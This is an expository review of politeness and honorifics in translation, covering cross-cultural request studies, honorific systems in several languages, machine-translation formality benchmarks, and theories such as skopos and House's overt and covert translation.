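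Codreanu and Debu (2025), in *Politeness in Requests*, repeated the exercise with ten Romanians. The participants imagined that they had forgotten their reading notes and had to ask a classmate for some. They chose among eight sentences, one for each strategy (counting the two kinds of hint as one), and ranked them for directness and politeness. Codreanu and Debu left out "please" and justifications so that only the strategies differed.

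Codreanu and Debu report that seven of the ten participants gave the same politeness ranking, with "Could you give me your notes?" first and hints fourth. They ranked "You'll have to give me your notes" last, below the bare imperative, although the imperative is three steps more direct on the project's scale. Another participant ranked the hint as the most polite, but Codreanu and Debu set that person's answers aside as a single case. The shared ranking fits Blum-Kulka's main result, but a study of ten people and one situation can't establish what Romanians in general think, and leaving out one participant's answers makes the agreement look stronger than it was.

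Ruytenbeek reviews the later research and concludes that politeness does not rise steadily with indirectness. Very indirect and complicated requests can seem less polite because they take too much effort to interpret or because they seem overdone. The numbering also makes the order of the steps look more certain than it is. An imperative is plausibly easier to recognise as a request than a hint is, but it is unclear why a question about ability should be less direct than a statement of want. Treating the steps as named categories is therefore safer than averaging their numbers.

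The scale doesn't transfer easily to other speech acts. An early scheme for complaints rated "You are really mean" as more direct than "You have ruined my blouse". Ruytenbeek points out that the first sentence is more offensive but doesn't mention what the speaker is complaining about. The scheme mixed up how clear a complaint is with how offensive it is.

People also hint for reasons other than politeness. Someone offering a bribe may hint so that they can deny it later. A translation that makes the offer explicit commits the writer to something they were careful not to say.

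### Directness among close acquaintances

Comparisons of how people phrase requests provide some of the clearest evidence against equating directness with rudeness. Marquez Reiter (1999), in *'Polite' and 'Impolite' Requests and Apologies in British English and Uruguayan Spanish*, asked university students in both countries to act out twelve situations. In both languages, requests were more direct when the two people were closer. Overall, however, very indirect, heavily mitigated requests were appropriate in British English, whereas Uruguayans expected less tentative ones.

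A Uruguayan student who asks a friend directly for something may be showing normal closeness, but a literal English translation of the request could sound bossy. Likewise, a Spanish translation that preserves every "I was wondering" and "possibly" could make a British friend seem distant.

The form of mitigation also varies. Marquez Reiter's coding includes diminutives, which are word endings that make something sound small, as when *un momento* ("a moment") becomes *un momentito*. English has few such endings, so a translator may have to use "just" or "quick" instead. Ogiermann, in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, finds that speakers of English, German, Polish and Russian prefer different grammatical and lexical downgraders. Conventionally indirect requests are the most frequent type in English and German, while researchers have described direct requests as central in Polish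 and Russian. An annotator who counted only the English downgraders would underestimate how polite a request is in one of the other languages.

### House and Kádár's revision

The original project chose two speech acts in advance, requests and apologies, and looked for their forms. House and Kádár (2023), in *Speech acts and interaction in second language pragmatics*, argue that this top-down approach misses problems that appear only during a conversation, including cases where speakers of one language use a different speech act altogether. House helped found the project, so she is partly criticizing her own work.

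House and Kádár object to researchers inventing categories such as "self-sacrifice" whenever a study seems to need one, because other researchers then can't repeat the analysis in another language. They use a closed list of 25 basic speech acts instead. House and Willis Edmondson drew up the first version in 1981 from English and German conversations, and later work tested it on large collections of texts in languages including Chinese, Japanese and Hungarian. House and Kádár concede that people may fairly ask why their list should be the only legitimate one, and answer that its speech acts are small enough to serve as building blocks for everything else. That doesn't prove the list is complete, but a fixed list makes it easier for annotators to compare their work.

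House and Kádár do not include refusal in their list of speech acts. They treat it as a move in an interaction, which speakers can make with various speech acts, such as stating an opinion or disclosing a fact about themselves. For example, "I have a class", in reply to an invitation to coffee, would be a disclosure used to refuse. Most researchers still call refusals speech acts, which does little harm if annotators also record how the speaker refuses. Replies to compliments need the same detail, because a single code for "compliment response" would group an American's thanks with a Chinese speaker's modest denial.

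Greetings show why it helps to start from the situation. Kádár, who learned Chinese as a foreign language, was puzzled that Chinese speakers often did not greet him when he expected them to. He and his colleagues therefore examined how conversations open, rather than collecting forms of greeting. They found that Chinese speakers often open with a remark such as *Qu nar*, "Where are you going?", without expecting an answer. In many contexts "Hi" would be a good English translation, but an annotator comparing speech acts one by one would see that the question was missing.

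House and Kádár use both core and situated categories for coding. An evaluator who compares two languages needs some codes that apply to both and some that apply to only one. The code for a grounder can apply to both, since people can give reasons for a request in any language, but a Japanese verb ending that marks respect needs its own code because English has no counterpart.

House and Kádár also borrow the terms "emic", for the view of an insider to a language and culture, and "etic", for an outsider's view, from the anthropologist Kenneth Pike. The codes for the Chinese window request (imperative, step 1, no downgraders) are etic. A Chinese speaker's judgment that it is a normal way to ask is emic. An evaluation needs both. An evaluator who only asks Japanese readers may learn that they dislike a translation but not which words caused the trouble. The codes describe the wording precisely,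 but the evaluator needs insiders' judgments to have a good reason to call it rude.

Before the main comparison, native speakers can help identify expressions worth comparing. Afterwards, interviews with them can test whether the analyst has interpreted the results correctly.

### The limits of elicited requests

A discourse completion task elicits requests by asking participants to write what they think they would say to an imaginary person to get a favour they don't need. They have one turn, so they can't start with a hint and become more direct if it fails. Marquez Reiter used open role-plays instead because critics faulted completion tasks for not producing natural speech acts in their full context. In a role-play the other person answers, but the participants are still students acting out an invented situation.

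Marquez Reiter notes that requests are easy to find in natural conversations but apologies are much less common, and that the researcher often doesn't know the speakers' age, class or education. With a questionnaire, everyone faces the same situation, and the researcher can change the hearer's rank while keeping everything else the same. House and Kádár consider natural and elicited data equally important. For language-learning research, they propose looking for conventions in large collections of texts first, then using completion tasks and interviews.

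Some of the usual objections to questionnaires are weaker for translated emails, because emails are written anyway and are normally finished before the recipient can respond. However, a student writing to an imagined senior colleague does not have to work with that person the following week, and so may choose more careful or more casual wording than an employee would. Real workplace emails, used with permission and with the names removed, would be a useful check on a baseline built from questionnaires.

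## Honorifics and forms of address

The English request "Could you send me the figures by Friday?" doesn't show whether the recipient is a boss or a friend. A natural version in Japanese, Korean or Hindi would, because it contains word forms that suit one and not the other. An honorific is a word form or grammatical ending that encodes respect or social relation. Languages differ in how many levels of respect they distinguish, which words carry them, and whether the respect goes to the reader or to someone else.

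### Familiar and polite pronouns

The simplest systems have two words for "you", such as German *du* and *Sie* or French *tu* and *vous*. Linguists call the familiar form T and the polite form V, after Latin *tu* and *vos*. The labels come from a 1960 article by Roger Brown and Albert Gilman, who explained the choice by power and solidarity. When the choice depends on power, a superior says T and receives V. When it depends on solidarity, both people use the same form, T if they are close acquaintances and V if they are strangers. Power and solidarity can conflict, for example when an employee writes to a boss who is also an old friend. They resemble the power and distance in Brown and Levinson's formula, but a writer who feels somewhere in between still has to choose one of two pronouns.

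The choice affects the verb form as well as the pronoun. In German, the Friday request is *Könnten Sie mir die Zahlen bis Freitag schicken?* to a boss and *Könntest du mir die Zahlen bis Freitag schicken?* to a friend. Copying the source's pronoun isn't safe even when both languages have the distinction. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) point out in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints* that mutual T is more widespread in Swedish than in French, so a translator who turned every Swedish T into *tu* would sometimes be too familiar.

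### Respect for the hearer and for the person mentioned

German *Sie* shows respect for the person addressed, while other honorifics show respect for the person a sentence is about. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She is a doctor". A Hindi speaker has to say either *ve chikitsak hain*, which honours the doctor, or *vaha chikitsak hai*, which doesn't. Bengali likewise has the respectful *tini* and the ordinary *shey* for "he" or "she", each with its own verb endings. The verb can show the level of respect when the pronoun is ambiguous, so an evaluator who checks only pronouns will miss some cases.

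Japanese has three main types of honorific form. Polite forms, such as the endings *desu* and *-masu*, show respect to the hearer. Respectful forms honour the person who does the action. Humble forms lower the speaker and so honour the person the action affects. In an example from *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2023), a teacher has praised a pupil, and the verb "praised" takes the respectful form *homete-irasshatta*. If the speaker visits the teacher, the ordinary verb *tazuneru* becomes the humble *ukagau*. Neither form has a polite ending, so a student could use either when chatting to a friend about the teacher.

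The right form also depends on whether the speaker is paraphrasing someone or quoting them directly. Suppose a speaker uses honorifics for Kimura, but Takahashi, who is senior to both, does not. The speaker uses the respectful *okaeri ni naru* when reporting in their own words that Takahashi says Kimura is going home, but the plain *kaeru* when quoting Takahashi directly.

Korean has honorifics for the subject of a sentence, its object and the hearer. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles for addressing the hearer, four of them formal and two for people on closer terms. Two of the formal styles are falling out of use. "It's raining" can be *Bi-ga omnida* in the formal *hapsyo* style, *Bi-ga wayo* in the everyday polite *haeyo* style, or *Bi-ga wa* in the casual *hae* style. Speakers have to choose an ending even when they remark on the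 weather, and Ide called this kind of obligatory choice discernment.

A Japanese employee would normally address a section head called Mori as *Mori-kachō* ("Section Chief Mori") or *Mori-san*, and would avoid any word for "you". *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) therefore codes address forms, among other features, in translated emails.

### The Friday request for a superior and a friend

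Here are constructed versions of the request in Japanese and Hindi:

| Language and recipient | Request | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, superior | *Kin'yōbi made ni sūji o okutte itadakemasen ka?* | Friday / by / figures / (object) / sending / can't receive (humble, polite) / (question) |
| Japanese, friend | *Kin'yōbi made ni sūji okutte kurenai?* | Friday / by / figures / sending / won't give me (plain) |
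| Hindi, superior | *Kya aap mujhe shukravar tak aankde bhej sakte hain?* | (question) / you (respectful) / me / Friday / by / figures / send / can (respectful) |
| Hindi, friend | *Kya tum mujhe shukravar tak aankde bhej sakte ho?* | (question) / you (familiar) / me / Friday / by / figures / send / can (familiar) |

The two Hindi versions differ in the pronoun and the last word. Both are worded for a male recipient, since *sakte* would be *sakti* for a woman.

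The Japanese versions have no word for "you", and they present the favour differently. The employee asks the superior whether they might humbly receive it, but asks the friend whether the friend will give it. Although the English sentence is the same, the coding scheme for requests would record a shift in perspective from the speaker to the hearer. An evaluator who counted this shift as an unwanted change would be marking down the translation for a normal result of choosing the right honorific.

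If the employee sends the superior the version meant for a friend, it will probably seem insolent. A friend might find the version meant for the superior cold, or take it as a joke.

### What English leaves out

A translator working from English has to infer the relationship between speaker and listener, sometimes from the wording alone. Sennrich and colleagues found that their system translated "You foolish boy" with the familiar pronoun even when they had asked for the polite one. But most sentences contain no such clue. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese and English, systems translating into Japanese often produce text that is too casual or misuse honorifics unless something controls the level of formality.

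No default level of politeness is neutral. A system that always used polite forms would translate most office email tolerably but make chats between friends sound stiff.

Translating into English raises the opposite problem, because the source marks the relationship between speaker and listener and English grammar has no equivalent way to mark it. In *LoCar*, a test of Korean-speaking car assistants, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) leave honorifics out of a table of translated examples because the differences would not show in English. A translator can sometimes convey the relationship with a title, a more tentative request or more formal vocabulary. Often it is better to drop the honorific, because an English reader loses nothing important if "It's raining" doesn't show how polite the Korean speaker was being.

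Losing an honorific in translation matters more when a speaker departs from their usual form. Mukherjee and colleagues mention that cricket fans who normally use honorifics for their players may stop using them in anger after a defeat. English "he" can't convey this change, so a translator has to express the anger with some other word or leave it out.

Honorifics can also help identify who did what. In a dialogue from Sekizawa and Yanaka, a boss asks whether there are any snacks left, and a junior worker answers *Nokori wa itadakimashita*, literally "Had the rest". The sentence has no subject, but its humble verb implies that the junior, or a group including the junior, ate them. An English translator must choose between "I" and "we", although the Japanese fits either. It is also unclear whether the junior is deferring to the boss or to another senior person who brought the snacks.

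### Telling the system which level to use

Early work on honorifics in neural machine translation mostly let the user specify the level of politeness, so the system did not have to infer it. Sennrich and colleagues trained an English–German system on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. They wrote rules that labelled the German sentences as polite, familiar or neutral, and added a matching marker to the English side of some of the training pairs. After training, a user could set the level by adding a marker to a new English sentence.

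The test used 2,000 English sentences containing a form of "you". Without a marker, the system produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 familiar ones. With the polite marker, it produced 1,728 polite and 64 familiar, and with the familiar marker, 28 polite and 1,831 familiar. The rest were neutral. The same rules labelled the training data and classified these translations, so any gaps in the rules would affect both.

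The choice of marker also affected the BLEU score, which was 20.7 without markers, 17.9 when all the markers were polite, and 23.9 when each marker matched the human translation. When a translation uses the wrong T or V form, the pronoun and its verb don't match the reference, so BLEU can detect such errors across a large test set.

*CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that directly measures formality in translation from English into French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. It has 600 test items per language, taken from online chats, phone conversations and simulated customer-service calls. Professional translators wrote a formal version of each item, then changed only what was necessary to make it informal, and marked the phrases that made each version formal or informal.

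A program looks for these phrases in a system's output. It labels a translation formal if it contains at least one marked phrase from the formal version and none from the informal version, and it labels informal translations the same way in reverse. It leaves everything else unlabelled. The benchmark's score is matched accuracy:

Matched accuracy = labelled translations at the requested level ÷ all labelled translations

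Suppose a user requests 100 formal translations, and the program labels 40 of them formal and 10 informal. The matched accuracy is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, because it leaves out the 50 translations that received neither label. A translation system could therefore raise its score by avoiding pronouns in difficult sentences.

To check the program, Nădejde and colleagues had professional translators label the output of two commercial systems. The program's formal and informal labels were right 90% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the translations that should have received one. It did worst on Japanese, probably because Japanese has so many ways to mark formality. Its Japanese labels were right 70% of the time, and it found 49% of the translations it should have labelled. Better systems have not solved the problem. When Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*,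 described the social situation to an LLM instead of naming a formality level, the metric could score only 39% of the Japanese translations.

The human labels also show that, when nobody specified a level, both systems tended to use formal Hindi and informal Italian but differed in Japanese, where one system's output was 74% formal and the other's only 29%. At least a fifth of these Japanese translations from each system mixed levels or omitted a necessary marker. A user who switched providers could unknowingly have implied a different relationship with a Japanese client.

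Nădejde and colleagues then trained systems to follow a formality marker. The systems averaged 82% matched accuracy on the kinds of conversation in their training data and 73% on customer-service calls, which were not in that data. IWSLT's *Formality track*, a 2023 contest at a spoken-language translation conference, reported matched accuracy alongside BLEU and COMET.

The benchmark tests only whether a system follows an instruction, so a perfect score doesn't show that the system could work out the right level of formality by itself. It also reduces Japanese to two levels, plain and polite. The dataset includes some translations with respectful or humble forms, but the experiments don't use them. The benchmark would therefore count a request ending in *okutte kudasai* ("please send") as formal, though a superior may well find it too direct.

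### Measuring the use of context

In a conversation, earlier sentences may reveal the relationship, so a good system should take them into account. Honda, Fernandes and Zerva (2023), in *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues*, measured how far a system did so when translating scripted office conversations. They listed common honorific word parts, including *desu*, *masu* and the *ukaga* of *ukagau*, and found where these occur in the human translations. At each place they compared two probabilities that the system gave to the correct honorific: p₀ when it had only the current English sentence, and p₁ when it also had the preceding ones. The score is the average of

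log(p₁ / p₀)

over all these places. A positive score means that context made the correct honorifics more likely. If context doubled a probability from 0.2 to 0.4, that place would contribute about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

The actual scores were 0.05 with one preceding sentence, 0.07 with two, and 0.06 with three or four. If the logarithms are again natural, 0.07 means the probability typically rose by about 7%, which is small. Many of the honorifics on the list are ordinary polite endings, which the system could probably predict in an office conversation without seeing the preceding sentences.

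Context helped most with the humble verb *ukagau* ("to visit"). In one example, a man called Takada tells a client that he will visit them at five o'clock the next day. Without context, the system left out the visit and had him introduce himself instead. When given the two preceding sentences, it used *ukagau*.

This method is better suited to studying a system than to grading its translations. It covers only places where the human translator used an honorific, so it can't detect honorifics that a system adds where they don't belong. It also requires access to the system's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for commercial LLMs.

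### Checking the endings

Since many honorifics are endings, a program can look for them directly. LoCar shows how much this can help. In that paper, Jeong and colleagues checked whether a car assistant kept to the *hapsyo*, *haeyo* or *hae* style its developers had chosen. They first used LLM judges, language models that score another system's output, but these tended to confuse neighbouring styles, especially *haeyo* and *hapsyo*.

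Jeong and colleagues therefore added a check before the judging. An LLM splits the response into sentences, and the check compares each sentence's ending with the chosen style. The whole response fails if any ending is wrong. Responses that pass go to three LLM judges, which assess the honorifics in context and decide by majority vote. With this check, agreement between judges and human annotators on honorifics rose from 0.69 to 0.94. The improvement was greatest for *hapsyo*, where one judge, GPT-5 mini, gained 52 percentage points.

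LoCar tests how assistants answer drivers, not how well they translate. Its evaluation set had 803 human-annotated examples across 13 criteria, only three of which concern honorifics. Jeong and colleagues can't release the full dataset because it contains a company's proprietary data. Still, the Korean endings that confused the judges look the same in translated text, so anyone who uses an LLM to judge Korean translations should consider adding a similar check.

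A sentence can have a polite ending and still contain an honorific mistake. If a Japanese host tells a guest *Dōzo itadaite kudasai* ("Please eat"), the ending is polite, but the verb is the humble one for eating, which lowers the guest. The host should use the respectful verb, as in *Dōzo meshiagatte kudasai*. To catch this mistake, a checker has to know who is eating.

Sekizawa and Yanaka tested this kind of knowledge in GPT-3. They told the model who used honorifics for whom and asked it to correct the verb in a sentence. With instructions alone, it got 21% of the simple sentences right. In almost all cases it only added a polite ending when the task required a respectful or humble verb. After training on 273 examples, it got 99% of the simple sentences right but only 23% to 45% of the more complex ones, depending on the type. Current models are far more capable, but the test's design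 is still useful because it separates respect for the hearer from respect for the people mentioned.

### Correct forms and fitting forms

The host's wording is incorrect because the humble verb is wrong for a guest's action, whatever the two people think of each other. A form can also be correct but not fit the situation, as when an employee sends *Okutte kurenai?* to a superior. An annotator can judge correctness from the sentence and a basic understanding of who did what. Judging whether a form fits requires knowing the relationship between the two people, and native speakers may disagree about the fit.

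Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, try to score automatically how well the honorifics in an email fit the relationship between writer and recipient. Their framework, JaSocial, covers six relationships: teacher to student, student to professor, employee to subordinate, employee to boss, and messages between friends and between colleagues. *JaSocial* (2025), an earlier description of the framework, reports 200 human-written emails for each relationship. Annotators label every sentence for what it does, such as apologising or requesting, and for its type of honorific.

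In one email, a student who has forgotten what the homework was writes to a friend under the subject line "Homework, help!!!" All four sentences are informal. Three contain an apology and two contain a request, so by JaSocial's count the email is 75% apology and 50% request.

Collected emails provide a typical profile for each type of email. In the profile for a student's enquiry to a teacher, a junior writes to a senior, mostly makes requests and gives thanks, and uses mainly humble forms. JaSocial compares a generated email with the profile by the relationship it seems to express and its proportions of speech acts and honorifics, then combines the results into a weighted score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues report that the framework shows current LLMs are limited in capturing cultural nuance.

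JaSocial's use of proportions is a weakness because an email could have the typical share of humble verbs but wrongly use one for the professor's action. JaSocial is also designed for emails that a model writes from scratch, so it would need changes before it could score translations. A translator can't add thanks to reach the typical proportion, so an evaluator would have to compare the translation's speech acts with those in the source and use the collected emails only to assess honorifics.

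### Who receives honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

Mukherjee and colleagues studied how writers use honorifics for the people they write about. They collected over 10,000 Wikipedia articles in Hindi and over 10,000 in Bengali, each about a single person, deity, animal or character. Using GPT-4o to label the openings, they found honorific forms in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones.

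Articles in both Hindi and Bengali tended to use honorifics for famous people and old people, and to omit them for people who were infamous, young or from other cultures. Only 83 subjects in Hindi were infamous and 66 were under 18, so those patterns rest on few articles. The gender difference is based on much more data. The ratios that Mukherjee and colleagues report imply that about 82% of men but only 68% of women received honorifics in Hindi, compared with 88% of men and 85% of women in Bengali. Malala Yousafzai, for example, receives honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi.

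Mukherjee and colleagues then tested six LLMs. In one task, a model wrote a paragraph about a named person directly in Hindi or Bengali. In another, it wrote the paragraph in English and then translated its own text. These are the percentages with honorifics:

| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 48.8 |
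| Llama 3.1 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 99.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma | 72.9 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 28.8 | 75.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 92.9 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Krutrim 2 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

In each language, five of the six models used fewer honorifics when translating than when writing in that language from the start. The drop is striking in GPT-4o's Bengali, because the model usually used honorifics when it wrote in Bengali directly. The likely explanation is that the English text didn't mark respect and the model didn't add it back, even though the prompt named the person.

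Some of the gap may be due to the paragraphs in the two tasks having different content. GPT-4o also did the labelling. In a check on 100 articles per language, it agreed with native speakers on 93% of the Hindi articles and 85% of the Bengali ones. It missed about 15% of the honorific articles in Bengali, which may make the Bengali percentages too low, but only a much larger error would explain a fall from 85% to 49%. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

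The right percentage is harder to determine. Two native speakers of each language said which forms they would use for 100 of the Wikipedia subjects. They chose honorifics about 81% of the time in Hindi and 91% in Bengali, somewhat more often than Wikipedia does, but they didn't always agree. Wikipedia's usage is also a questionable target, because translations that matched it in Hindi would be less respectful to women than to men.

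## Whether to keep the source's effect or follow the target's norms

An evaluator needs a standard for calling a translation "appropriate", and there are three main candidates. The translation could be as polite as the source, use the form that a target-language speaker would normally use in the same situation, or suit a stated purpose.

Evaluators of LLM translations use three standards. Some automatic scores are higher when a translation matches the politeness of its source. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Japanese readers judge translated emails by their own norms. Merx and colleagues check whether a translation fits an instruction about its audience and tone. The same translation can do well by one standard and badly by another.

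### Fitness for a purpose

Hans Vermeer proposed skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "purpose", in 1978. Its main rule is that a translation's purpose determines how to translate. The purpose often comes from a translation brief, which specifies details such as the audience and tone. According to *Text Typology and Skopos Theory*, keeping the source's effect is an exception under this theory, for when the brief requires it.

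*A functional typology of translations* (Nord, 2018) distinguishes documentary from instrumental translation. A documentary translation is a record of a communication between other people, while an instrumental one communicates with the new readers directly. One of Nord's documentary examples is "I do not give (it) to you with the left hand", a translation of a speaker's excuse for passing something with the left hand. That wording would suit a book about customs, but it would confuse an English speaker who was being handed something. An instrumental translation might be "Excuse my left hand". An instrumental translation of a sign may be a stock phrase, such as "No entry" for *Zutritt verboten!* ("Entry forbidden!").

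The translation scholar Anthony Pym objected that the theory produces "mercenary experts" who will serve any purpose that pays. In *Function plus Loyalty*, Nord (2007) answers with the principle of loyalty, which she added to the theory in 1989. Under this principle, translators are responsible to the author, the client and the reader, and should respect the author's intentions as far as they can establish them. They may also have to disclose their purpose. For example, when Nord and the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger published a German New Testament in 1999, they explained their approach in the preface. In one verse they added the word "new", in square brackets, before "creation".

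Nord holds that once a translator has defined a translation's purpose, critics can judge only whether the translation achieves it. This standard is too lenient if the translator can choose a purpose to suit the result, so an evaluator should set the purpose before seeing any output.

House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, objects that skopos theorists never define a text's function clearly enough to test, and that they reduce the original to an offer of information that the translator can use or ignore. Loyalty answers the second objection well because it gives the author a say again. It doesn't help much with the first, since an evaluator still has no procedure for telling from the wording whether a translation fulfils its purpose.

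### Overt and covert translation

House's own model does include a procedure. The evaluator first identifies the source's genre and analyses the text along three dimensions. Field is the subject and activity. Tenor is the relationship between writer and reader, including power, distance and attitude. For the Friday request, it would include a junior writing to a senior. Mode covers such things as whether the text is spoken or written. The evaluator then analyses the translation in the same way and compares the two.

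A translation should aim for a function equivalent to the source's, both ideational (the content) and interpersonal (the relationship between writer and reader). How closely it should match the source in other ways depends on whether it is overt or covert. An overt translation lets the foreign setting show, and its readers "eavesdrop" on a text meant for others. A covert translation reads like an original text in the target language.

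| Should it match the source? | Overt translation | Covert translation |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Only by giving readers access to the original's function | Yes |
| Genre | Yes | Yes |
| Field, Tenor and Mode | Yes | Not strictly |
| Wording | Yes | Not strictly |

A translated novel about a Colombian village is usually overt in this sense. A computer manual is usually covert, because its readers want to operate the computer and don't care who wrote the original. Most work emails also call for covert translation, because their readers are the people they address, like the senior colleague who receives the Friday request.

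In a covert translation, the translator applies what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to the target community's communicative norms. House argues that the translator should assume the two cultures are compatible unless there is evidence of a difference from research rather than intuition. If the translator changes the text without such evidence, House calls the result a covert version rather than a translation.

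House developed the model for human translators, but in *An Interview with Juliane House* she asks why we need to distinguish between AI and human translations. An LLM that makes a text sound more Japanese without good reason would presumably also produce a covert version.

### Evidence on German and English directness

House has studied German and English more than any other language pair. *Covert Translation, Language Contact, Variation and Change* (House, 2006) reports that German speakers tend to be more direct and explicit, focus on content and make up their wording as they go, while English speakers tend to be more indirect and implicit, attend more to the other person and use more stock phrases.

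Philburn (2003), in *Facework in English and German Sociable Episodes*, reviews the studies behind these contrasts. In 1981, House and Gabriele Kasper started from the observation that English speakers often find Germans impolite. They found that the Germans made complaints and requests more directly, and tended to intensify complaints in a conflict where English speakers softened them. Two studies from 1989 confirmed the difference for requests. House also found that English speakers opened conversations with more "how are you?" exchanges, while Germans were more likely to close them by summing up what had been said. When making an offer, Germans more often referred to themselves ("Can I...?"), where English speakers might say "Would you like me to...?"

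Blum-Kulka and House warned against concluding that Germans are less polite, because directness does not necessarily seem rude to people who value clarity and sincerity more than not imposing on others. An English translation of a direct German complaint may therefore need softening to sound as reasonable as the original.

The studies cover several kinds of speech and mostly agree, which is good evidence that some difference exists. However, House wrote or co-wrote most of them, and the main ones date from 1979 to 1989. House describes the preferences as tendencies on a continuum that change over time. They are also weaker than the phrase "Germans are direct" suggests. Ogiermann found that conventionally indirect requests are the most common type in German too, so the Friday request should stay a question (*Könnten Sie...?*). A system that turned it into a bare imperative on the theory that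 Germans like directness would make it ruder.

House's later work examines whether English is changing German norms. By 2006 the project had collected about 550 texts, mainly popular science articles, business communication and computer instructions. Becher, House and Kranich report in *Convergence and divergence of communicative norms through language contact in translation* that translation makes the two languages converge only under some conditions, and they found no sign of convergence in modal verbs. Almost all of the project's texts are published, so they can't show how Germans now word a request to a colleague.

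### Three Japanese versions of the Friday request

Here are three constructed translations of the request for a senior colleague in Japan:

- **Plain polite:** *Kin'yōbi made ni sūji o okutte moraemasu ka?* ("Can I get you to send the figures by Friday?", with a polite ending but no humble verb)
- **Humble:** *Kin'yōbi made ni sūji o okutte itadakemasen ka?* (the same request with a humble verb)
- **Apologetic:** *Oisogashii tokoro mōshiwake arimasen ga, kin'yōbi made ni sūji o okutte itadakemasen deshō ka?* ("I'm sorry to ask when you are busy, but...", followed by an even more tentative form of the humble request)

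Suppose also that collected emails show that juniors in Japanese offices usually begin such requests with an apology. The purpose is to send a courteous message in an office chat where people keep things short. The rankings would then be:

| Version | Same amount of softening as the source | Usual form in a Japanese email | Courteous, short chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain polite | 1 | 3 | 3 |
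| Humble | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Apologetic | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A different version is best by each standard. The plain polite version adds the least to the English, but may sound too familiar to a superior. The reader would expect the apologetic version in an email, but it is long for a chat. The last column would change with another brief. If a manager were investigating a complaint about the junior's tone, the best translation might be the plain polite one, with a note that the English was an ordinary courteous request.

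"As polite as the source" can also mean two things. It can mean the same amount of politeness, as in the table, or the same distance from what is normal. The second meaning gives a simple rule:

target politeness = target norm + (source politeness − source norm)

Suppose, with invented numbers on a ten-point scale, that requests to a senior colleague normally score 5 in English and 8 in Japanese. The Friday request is ordinary, so it scores 5. Copying the amount gives a Japanese request at 5, three points below what the reader expects. Keeping the distance from the norm gives 8 + (5 − 5) = 8, which is the Japanese norm. So for an ordinary message, a translator keeps the source's effect by following the target's norms.

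This rule seems close to what House means by an equivalent interpersonal function. It is also practical because nobody has to decide whether a 5 in English equals a 5 in Japanese. English speakers can judge how unusual the source is, and Japanese speakers can judge the translation. But the rule assumes that a three-point drop means about the same in both languages, which is hard to verify.

House would have doubts about relying on these reactions. In 1964, Eugene Nida proposed that a good translation should produce a response in its readers equivalent to the response the original produced in its own readers. House argues that tests of this idea failed to capture translation quality and largely ignored the source text. Asking a second group of readers about the source text brings it into the test, but doesn't answer the objection that such tests fail to capture quality.

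### Deliberate rudeness

The standards conflict most when a writer means to be rude. Suppose a manager writes to a colleague:

> I have asked you three times. Send me the figures by Friday.

A system that follows the usual Japanese form might produce "I'm sorry to trouble you again when you are busy, but could you send me the figures by Friday?" Japanese raters who see only the translation may give it full marks. The colleague gets a pleasant reminder and doesn't learn that the manager is running out of patience.

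In the invented numbers, this message might score 2 where the English norm is 5. Following the Japanese norm gives 8, which hides the anger. Copying the amount gives 2, which is six points below the Japanese norm and could turn irritation into a serious insult. Keeping the three-point distance from the norm gives 5, which is noticeably cold but not outrageous.

House calls covert translation "more deceptive" than overt translation because it conceals that the text began in another language and culture. In the manager's case, the translation would also mislead the reader about the writer's attitude, which is much worse. It would fail House's test too, because it changes the interpersonal function.

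Some instructions to raters may encourage this kind of improvement. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) has people rate functional equivalence, fidelity and naturalness on separate scales. This is sensible, since the pleasant reminder could score well for naturalness and badly for fidelity. But the top grade for functional equivalence goes to a translation that "captures and enhances all intended functions of the source", and a rater could reasonably decide that a courteous reminder enhances a curt one.

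Harsh wording isn't always a sign of unusual anger. House and Kasper concluded that attacking the other person's identity seems taboo in Britain but acceptable to Germans under certain conditions. An evaluator therefore has to find out how the source would sound to its own readers before deciding how harsh the translation should be. A translator who keeps all the polite phrases in a sarcastic request, such as "I wonder whether you might possibly find a moment to do your job", may lose the sarcasm if the target language doesn't use those phrases sarcastically.

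### Objections to adaptation

The oldest objection is that translators should reproduce what the author said and leave its interpretation to the reader. A theologian made this complaint about Berger and Nord's New Testament, which says Jesus has the right to interpret the Sabbath in people's favour where other translations call him "Lord of the Sabbath". Nord replies that the Greek phrase meant this at the time, so the literal translation is the misleading one. The same reply applies to the Friday request, because a literal version can make a respectful junior look presumptuous.

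But Nord and Berger's defence relies on evidence about how people used the phrase, which can't show that a particular writer wanted the usual effect. House and Kádár explicitly exclude individual quirks from cross-cultural pragmatics, which studies conventions shared by groups. A chief executive may be known for short, informal messages and may want to sound that way in Japan too. A translator who knows only the norms would remove this trait. With emails, the system can easily avoid this by asking the user, who is often the writer.

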